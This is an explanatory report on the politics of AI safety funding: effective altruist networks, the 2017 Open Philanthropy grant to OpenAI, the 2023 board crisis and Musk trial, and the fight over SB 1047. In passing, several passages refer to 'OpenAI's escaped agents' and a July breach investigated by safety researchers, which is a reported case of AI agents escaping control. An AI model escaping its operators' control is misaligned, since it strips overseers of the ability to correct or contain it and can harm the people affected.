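Sometimes the records show who created an organisation as well as who pays for it. Humans First began as a bipartisan campaign against unregulated AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), dozens of supporters met in a New York church hall in March 2026, with an associate of Steve Bannon and an organiser from the left-wing Sunrise Movement present. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters signed its letter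 asking him to have the most powerful AI models examined and approved before release.

Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. In July, Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cited Fox News Digital, which had seen incorporation records listing Center staff as the group's first employees, and NBC News, which had reported that the Center lent the group start-up money. According to The Dossier, a right-wing publication, the Center itself received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

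Kremer did not dispute the group's origins. She told the Examiner that the group had already separated from the Center when she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that he had not donated to the Center for several years. Nobody has shown whose donations paid for the loan.

The Dossier called Humans First a front in March, when the group was bipartisan, and treated its conservative relaunch in April as confirmation. If both a bipartisan campaign and a conservative one count as proof, it is hard to see what could have disproved the theory. The network that Townhall called "hidden" included a chapter of the Illinois Green Party, which Humans First had named on its own website as a protest organiser.

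The biggest number in the affair is a poor measure of spending on AI. The Examiner cited a claim by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total covers political donations, lobbying and grants of many kinds, and it is well above what Coefficient Giving had reported giving to all causes by late 2025.

### The maps of autumn 2026

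After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, several people tried to map the whole network. Just before releasing her map, the pseudonymous activist DataRepublican explained that right-wing users of X had suspected a campaign and begun tracing money through nonprofits. The label "effective altruism" kept appearing, so she made it the subject of her largest project.

Her essay suggests a motive, which a map doesn't show. She argues that if extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every other consideration, so effective altruists will accept coercion, world government or help from China to stop AI. This is a recognised problem for anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. But many people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, think the danger is large, so they don't need the argument about tiny chances. Showing that a philosophy could justify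 extreme measures also doesn't show that particular people took them.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, went further and alleged a "premeditated" effort to win support for a slowdown. It started with the people behind "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees, and the researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents. For each, it listed forum accounts, past jobs, funders, political donations, and in some cases whom they had married, dated or lived with. It said the statement called on the government to slow AI down, although the signatories had asked for the tools that a slowdown would need.

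Others applied the method elsewhere. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared outside evaluators of AI models with the experts who once advised social media companies on disinformation. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, published in the student publication The Harvard Salient, examined a job advertisement for paid campus organisers. From the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (November 2026) argued that money meant for distant strangers increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Grant records could largely settle that claim, unlike most claims about hidden motives.

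### The White House memo

The Trump administration took up the subject in the same weeks. In mid-September, after AI executives had called for a slower pace, a Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported the post and remarks by Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, who called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that groups linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

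A memo then began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported on 24 September, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House. The memo stated that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it named Dario Amodei as one of the network's builders and pointed to the marriage of his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy.

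The family tie is real, but the rest of the memo relied largely on association. It listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to Amodei, and mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to those issues either. Daniela Amodei had already told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruist".

By November the memo was being made to sound more official. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) called it "a White House memo", although an outsider wrote it. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were strange enough that people could honestly misunderstand them, and that he saw the attention as a chance to explain them.

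Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, sees the campaign as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. An Economist editorial, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, said critics "find it easier to play the nerd than the ball". If the campaign was meant to discredit public anxiety, its early results were poor. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

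People outside effective altruism also supported oversight. According to Mint, a White House team had spent months preparing an order for extended government review of AI models when Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI-led attacks on the banks, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were unhappy with the decision. Their position was close to the safety community's, and no one has shown that either received a grant from Moskovitz.

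### Does shared funding show coordination?

Most of these investigations infer that groups are working to a common plan because they share a funder and want similar things. But AI safety has very few large funders, so even groups that have never spoken to one another often share one.

As an invented example, suppose 60% of AI safety organisations have had a grant from the biggest funder. If someone picks four of them at random, the chance that at least two share that funder is 82%. Suppose the chance would be 95% among four organisations that had planned a campaign together. Finding the shared funder multiplies the odds of a joint plan by only about 1.2 (95 divided by 82). A more realistic example would probably make the inference even weaker, because the people who map these ties also count former employers, forum accounts and old housemates, and with enough kinds of tie to choose from,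 some link is almost certain.

Timing is also weak evidence of coordination. The Stanford Review pointed out that bills, reports and essays came out in quick succession after OpenAI's breach in July, but people who care about AI safety would have reacted to a breach like that whether or not they had talked first.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, applied the method to the other side and ran into the same difficulty. Johnston, who sympathizes with the safety groups, collected more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult. Each line of attack became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen's firm or industry-backed groups such as Leading the Future.

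But Johnston looked for accounts promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. He found active critics with no known ties, including some on the left, and conceded that the safety groups are well funded too. The government's part in the backlash doesn't have to be inferred, because officials spoke in their own names and the Defense Department used its own account.

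Better evidence of coordination would include messages that settle timing or wording, shared drafts, a grant that requires the recipient to take a position, or a funder that drops people who disagree. A few of the investigations found evidence like this. The papers and loan behind Humans First show that another organisation set it up. "Pacing the Frontier" credited two nonprofits with organisational support, so its signatories had help.

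The Stanford Review's best evidence is that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon, clearly arranged in advance, 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. Although he had no followers, three accounts shared his post within 15 minutes, including those of a lawyer at one of the two nonprofits and a well-known AI forecaster. Someone had probably told them to expect it, though they could also have read the interview. This is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement, perhaps with friends' help. It doesn't connect him to the July statement, let alone the breach, and campaigns normally plan their publicity.

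None of these investigations produced a message in which a funder told a grantee what to say, but a funder may not need to give instructions. If it chooses people who already share its concerns, they will push in the same direction anyway, and those who have doubts may keep quiet for fear of losing the next grant. This kind of influence can matter a great deal, but it would leave no trace except the grants themselves. A careful comparison of funded and unfunded people would therefore be more useful than another map.

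### What the replies leave unanswered

The inference is weak, but the facts that the investigators found still matter, and some of the replies missed the point. In 2023 Stretton objected that fellows might work on issues in which their funder had a policy interest. Levine answered that nobody was acting for financial gain, but a funder that wants a law passed for selfless reasons still has an interest in that law, so Stretton's objection stands. Skaggs's request for disclosure also stands, because voters might want to know who pays the person briefing their senator even if Zwetsloot could truthfully say that Horizon pursued no policy goals.

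Kremer's reply has a similar gap. Whether or not any of Moskovitz's money reached Humans First, the group began with staff and a loan from a San Francisco nonprofit, and it now presents itself as a conservative grassroots movement. People who signed its letter might have wanted to know how it started before they signed, though many may already have known.

The donors' own fortunes raise the most important unanswered question. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. This answers the charge of greed, but his philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic prospers. That link has since become more important. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated OpenAI's breach, runs on a $36 million grant, and that a further $40 billion a year for such work depends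 on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Researchers who judge those companies may therefore depend indirectly on the companies' share prices.

That is a real conflict of interest, and it requires no secret plan. It would also influence the safety groups in the opposite direction from the one most of the maps show. If money were driving these groups, they would have reason to go easy on the AI companies until the listings were over, but the Stanford Review accused them of trying to slow those companies down.

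## How OpenAI's board crisis reopened the decision to back OpenAI

AI safety donors had ties to AI companies long before those companies planned to sell shares. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit just over a year old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. People argued about the grant on the community's forums and blogs from the start, but it got little attention elsewhere until late 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and reporters wanted to know who the directors were and how they had joined the board.

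### The 2017 bet

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a bigger arrangement. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, particularly the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky would oversee that work with one other director and visit about once a week. He planned to push for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and careful study of future policy problems.

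Open Philanthropy thought the few leading AI organisations would largely determine how much safety research got done and how seriously people took it, and that OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google, fitted that description best. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might be safer, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

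Open Philanthropy was also unusually frank about its conflicts of interest. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. But it also wrote that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on its technical advisers' views, and it did not say whether it had asked Amodei and Christiano, so two OpenAI employees may have helped to choose their own employer.

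Within weeks, Hoffman (2017) criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, writing that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if OpenAI had little use for the money, it must be getting something else, namely Open Philanthropy's public endorsement.

Researchers who worried about AI made a similar bet with their careers, and some outsiders trusted the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, became a director in November 2018. She later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, which she believed would resist investor pressure (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Open Philanthropy's influence looked considerable for a time. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI announced that its remaining directors were Altman, Karnofsky, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever,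 which gave Karnofsky one vote in four.

In 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. Seven of OpenAI's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic.

### Five days in November

By November 2023 Karnofsky had left the board, whose six remaining members were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank, and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. On Thursday 16 November she, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) uses messages that came out at a trial to reconstruct much of what followed.

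- Friday 17 November: OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving and that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The board's explanation was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors also removed Brockman from the board.
- Saturday 18 November: By Sutskever's later account, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call that weekend, Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended.
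- Sunday 19 November: The board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, whom she described to Altman as "rando twitch guy". She and Altman exchanged 78 texts between early evening and the next morning. Around 2:30 a.m. he asked whether things were going well or badly, and she answered "Directionally very bad".
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, eventually more than 750, threatened to go unless the directors resigned. Murati was the first to sign their letter. Sutskever signed it too.
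- Tuesday 21 November: The directors agreed to bring Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat and served with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

### Filling the silence

The directors had accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example. Readers wanted a reason, and a year after FTX's bankruptcy, effective altruism was an easy explanation.

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), published on the Tuesday, described the affair as effective altruism's second major crisis in a year. It said that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had "deep ties" to the movement and that Sutskever's views were generally sympathetic to it. The reporter argued that the movement was strangely detached from practical expertise. The directors had apparently not consulted lawyers or communications staff, which the article compared to Bankman-Fried's habit of surrounding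 himself with fellow believers.

Jaan Tallinn, who had put millions into both the movement and AI companies, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He thought the world should not rely on them. His point differed from the reporter's, since a governance scheme can be fragile whoever runs it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely replied the next day in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* He accepted that Toner and McCauley were deeply involved in effective altruism, and thought OpenAI's earlier claim that none of its directors were effective altruists was nonsense. But the case against D'Angelo was only that he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and made some remarks about AI that Semafor did not link to. The Effective Altruism Forum mentioned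 Toner 87 times, McCauley 24 times and D'Angelo never. Lovely pointed out that Alan Turing, like Sutskever, had worried about superintelligent machines. He also noted that Bankman-Fried had supplied $10 million of the $25 million Semafor raised before its launch, which the article did not disclose.

The facts favored Lovely in this argument. Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so Toner and McCauley needed the support of two directors who had only slight connections to the movement. Lovely also found the comparison with FTX ironic. The Alameda executives who distrusted Bankman-Fried in 2018 had no power to remove him, whereas OpenAI's directors could remove Altman, and the movement was now being blamed because two of its members had used that power.

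### What the directors and investigators said later

In December 2023 the new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board's one-sentence explanation had been accurate. It found that the directors removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or the company's finances. They had acted within their powers, but they had hurried, and they had not warned the people most affected, conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether it justified removal. The board that received these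 findings had good reason to want the matter closed, and outsiders could not check the summary against the report.

Toner gave her account that May, two days after she and McCauley criticised OpenAI's governance in The Economist, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. In the podcast interview transcribed in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had come out, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, though he often described himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

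Toner also described a conflict with Altman that made her look less neutral. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, while the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

Toner's account and WilmerHale's are easier to reconcile than they look. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but by her account they could no longer trust what Altman told them. A board that can't trust what its CEO says has trouble judging whether the company's products are safe.

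### Under oath

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026, and jurors heard from four of the people most involved in Altman's firing.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that there had been no single cause for Altman's firing. The directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about lies, resistance to the board and complaints from senior staff. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

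Murati had criticised Altman to the directors and then helped him return. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as worrying that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she called her complaints "completely management related". She had wanted him to stay, pressed the board to justify itself more fully, and feared that the company would fall apart. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision.

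The longest document against Altman was a 52-page memo by Sutskever, which accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever had worked on the evidence for about a year. His sworn deposition of October 2025 suggests a less organised effort. In the pages reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not been planning it, because it wasn't feasible. He prepared the memo after one of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

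Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo named several people who could confirm or deny its stories. Sutskever had not spoken to any of those OpenAI's lawyer asked him about, and said that in some cases doing so "didn't occur to me". One section accused Altman of lying about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the company's internal safety board. Sutskever conceded that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed that review. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

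The memo is therefore weaker evidence than its length suggests. Where Sutskever repeated what Murati told him, their accounts count as one source. Some of the directors' complaints do have separate support. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, though she may be biased because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The general charge that Altman kept the board badly informed looks well supported, though several of the specific stories do not.

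This testimony strongly undercuts the theory that effective altruists plotted the dismissal. The complaints began with two senior executives, and the request for evidence probably came from the director with the weakest ties to the movement. The testimony gives more support to Semafor's charge of inexperience. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters, though D'Angelo ran a technology company and Sutskever was himself a director.

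Views about AI risk seem to have mattered more once Altman had gone. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return, and that letting this happen would betray its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit with a legal duty to humanity could reach that conclusion, but people whose jobs and shares were at stake were unlikely to accept it. Sutskever also remembered Toner as the director most supportive of merging with Anthropic.

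### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about the time limits on the verdict form and did not decide the accusations.

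Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge had suggested he would struggle, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence. That summer, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as something Musk had promised. His company xAI had already begun a separate appeal against OpenAI over trade secrets.

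The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, all more than a year before the board crisis. Jurors could therefore decide the case without judging whether Altman had misled his directors in 2023.

### Four decisions under examination

Between them, the press, WilmerHale and the lawyers examined the board's membership, legal structure and silence, and much more briefly, Open Philanthropy's original grant.

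OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, pressed Sutskever on the board's membership. She asked where Toner and McCauley lived, how often they came to the office and whether he considered them experts in AI safety. She then led him from Toner to her former employer, Open Philanthropy, to its chief, Karnofsky, and to his in-laws, the Amodeis, and Anthropic. Activists who map the movement's connections use the same method, and by itself it doesn't show that Toner acted for anyone. But the merger talks make these connections more relevant than usual. Toner favoured handing OpenAI to the Amodeis, so she should expect questions about her links to them.

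Chance also shaped the board. Sutskever said he had waited until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that this happened when several members left in quick succession for different reasons. The safety community had not planned for its allies to hold the deciding votes that autumn.

The board's design gave the directors the right to dismiss Altman but no control over the staff, money and computing power that he could take elsewhere. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in danger. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. His mistake was foreseeable, because the share sale was no secret and anyone could have asked how the staff would react. Tallinn's remark about fragility is largely right, though founders such as Altman and Musk shaped OpenAI's structure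 more than effective altruists did.

The directors' silence is harder to judge. Publishing their evidence would have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of it, and might have brought lawsuits. But evidence too sensitive to publish needed careful checking before anyone acted on it, and the directors do not seem to have contacted the witnesses Sutskever's memo suggested. Their silence also harmed effective altruists, who for months had to answer for a dismissal that most of them knew nothing about.

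### Did backing OpenAI speed up AI or buy influence?

Before the crisis, members of the safety community were already asking what the grant had achieved. In an interview quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a forum discussion apparently from 2023, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people thought OpenAI had done more harm than good by advancing and hyping AI. He agreed that, all else equal, faster progress was bad because it left less time to prepare.

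Critics who believe the grant sped up AI can point to money, people and reputation. The grant was less than a quarter of 1% of Microsoft's $13 billion, but it looks larger beside the $38 million that Musk gave in OpenAI's early years. Altman testified that Musk withdrew his funding as he distanced himself from OpenAI. The grant ran for three years from 2017, so part of it probably arrived when OpenAI had just lost its main donor.

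The people probably mattered more. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers, which began as safety research and later made ChatGPT pleasant enough for the public to use. Hoffman's point about endorsement also applies, since a young researcher who worried about AI could more easily justify working at OpenAI if the largest safety funder had a seat on its board.

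Defenders reply that backing OpenAI gave Open Philanthropy influence at a company that was going to matter anyway. A participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* described Karnofsky as "holding space" for safety and governance and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

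OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its 2023 computing power was less generous than it sounded. Someone in the 2023 discussion noted that the computing power used for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, it would multiply about 311 times in four years, and a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only about 0.06% of the 2027 amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. Jan Leike, who had helped lead it, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who worked on a different safety team, told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had shifted from research towards commercial products and that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience of safety.

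The grant may not have sped up AI much or given Open Philanthropy much bargaining power, because OpenAI may not have needed the money. The participant who described Karnofsky's role called it a misunderstanding to think that Open Philanthropy had helped bring OpenAI into existence. By this account, Altman's attitude at the time was that the funder was welcome to join but that OpenAI would manage without it.

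That argument applies better to the money than to the people or the endorsement. It seems likely that the $30 million changed little, that the researchers sped things up somewhat, and that the board seats gave the safety community real influence only while nobody powerful objected to how it was used. The failure of November 2023, which critics weigh heavily, was a single test under extreme conditions and is weak evidence about what Karnofsky achieved in ordinary meetings years earlier.

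Judged by what people knew in 2017, Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI was partly sound and partly doubtful. Open Philanthropy correctly predicted, when few others were paying attention, that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important if AI advanced quickly. But its hope that a partnership would steer the company rested on one director's vote and on goodwill between housemates and friends, which were visibly fragile at the time. Many of the same people later placed a comparable bet on Anthropic.

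### What a lawsuit brings out

Journalists covered whatever was surprising and easy to tell about the dismissal, while the lawyers in Elon Musk's lawsuit looked for whatever might help their side win and could force people to answer. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that thousands of pages became public in January 2026, including parts of the depositions of Toner, McCauley, Murati, Sutskever and Altman. By then the first stories were more than two years old, and Musk's grievance had kept the dismissal under examination, much as a public inquiry might have.

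Having two hostile sides also improved the evidence. Musk's lawyers brought out the accusations against Altman, and OpenAI's lawyers then showed how much of the memo was second-hand. A reporter sympathetic to one side might have reported only the evidence that helped that side.

But both sides left out a great deal. Musk's lawsuit was about promises made years before Altman's 2023 dismissal, but he needed the jury to distrust Altman, so his team "devoted significant time" to the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how the team used the former directors' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI complained in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had picked misleading snippets from Brockman's private journal.

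Judges and lawyers narrowed the subject further. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). When Eddy asked about the board's procedures, Sutskever's lawyer repeatedly objected that the questions were irrelevant and a waste of time. The lawyer also stopped Sutskever from saying what his OpenAI shares were worth, which might have helped explain why he changed sides. He told the court in May that they were worth about $7 billion.

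Neither Musk's case nor Altman's depended on whether Open Philanthropy should have backed OpenAI, so neither man stood to gain from asking what Karnofsky had urged on the board, how he had voted on the for-profit subsidiary, or whether safety researchers would have done more good elsewhere. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had planned to examine some of this itself in an in-depth review after three years. The review was meant to consider whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk and whether the partnership was helping to make it one. It was due in 2020, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published it.

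## How opponents of SB 1047 put safety advocates' choices on trial

Opponents of SB 1047, like the lawyers in Musk's lawsuit, looked for facts that would help them win. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto the bill, so an accusation that turned people against its sponsors by then was useful even if somebody disproved it later.

The most active opponents had a lot of money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), or a16z, wrote in a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. It also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage startups, wrote a letter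 opposing the bill, and over 140 companies signed the letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

### What the bill required

Wiener published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill the following February. Three groups sponsored it, which in California means they helped shape and promote it. They were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.

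The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The fine for a first violation would have been at most 10% of the cost of the computing power used in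 training, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million, though the state could also have sought damages.

Other clauses protected whistleblowers, required data centres to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. As opposition grew, Wiener weakened it. In August a committee passed it with amendments meant to make it "more palatable to Silicon Valley", as the Los Angeles Times (2024) put it. Legislators dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and kept only a smaller board. They also lowered the bill's safety standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

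The most important change, made at Anthropic's request, barred the attorney general from suing a company for careless safety practices until a disaster had happened or was imminent. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that this greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. Some former sympathisers gave up on the bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha complained in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the technology lobby had turned a watchdog into a lapdog.

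The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9 the next day. The Assembly would have needed 54 votes to override a veto, so opponents now had to persuade only Newsom.

### "EA just doing EA things"

The simplest attack on the bill was to call it an effective altruist project. Goldman reported that when someone on X listed supporters with ties to the movement, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, replied "EA just doing EA things".

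Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made the fullest case that August in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy and had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also wrote that Open Philanthropy had earlier given about $5 million to pro-housing groups, including $500,000 to California YIMBY by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. After the veto, the newsletter From the New World connected the Center to Bankman-Fried as well.

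Nathan Calvin, then the senior policy lawyer at the Center's lobbying arm, had said in a podcast that his group gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Supporters could also point to backers with no stake in effective altruism. Economic Security California Action wanted AI's benefits shared more widely and supplied the idea for CalCompute. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill too, though its main worry was AI that copied its members' voices and took their jobs.

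The charge was largely right about where the bill came from. Scott Alexander, a writer popular with rationalists and effective altruists, confirmed part of it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, writing that his former girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener, who took it to heart and began thinking about how to help. But a bill's origins are little evidence of its merits when anyone can read the text. The housing grants add almost nothing to the charge, since Wiener and Open Philanthropy both wanted more housing, and that doesn't show that either took instructions from the other on AI.

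Ball also wrote that almost all relevant parties outside effective altruism opposed the bill, but ordinary Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had worked out together. Supporters arranged that poll because opponents had released one with slanted wording. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before, so the result shows that they liked the poll's description of it.

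### Could founders go to jail?

The most alarming claim was that founders could go to prison. Y Combinator wrote in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, argued in an interview with his own firm, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), that no rational founder or academic would "risk jail time or financial ruin just to advance the state of the art".

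The claim rested on a clause that, until August, required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they were complying with the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* noted that perjury in California can carry up to four years in prison, and described a hypothetical case in which prosecutors investigate a developer because a criminal used its model to write an email.

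But perjury means lying, and Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model are not perjury. Midha had been less careful than the introduction to his own interview, which warned only that "misrepresenting" a model's capabilities could lead to jail.

In its August reply, a16z made a better argument. Company officers would have to swear to estimates of how large a disaster might be and how likely their precautions were to fail. Nobody can measure these well, so lawyers would tell officers to list every conceivable danger, and the state would learn very little from the certificates.

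Brookings listed the jail claim among four significant misrepresentations of the bill. A defendant must knowingly state something false to be convicted, and prosecutors rarely bring such cases. Brookings also noted a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause, and treated whether lying about a safety protocol should be a crime as a separate question.

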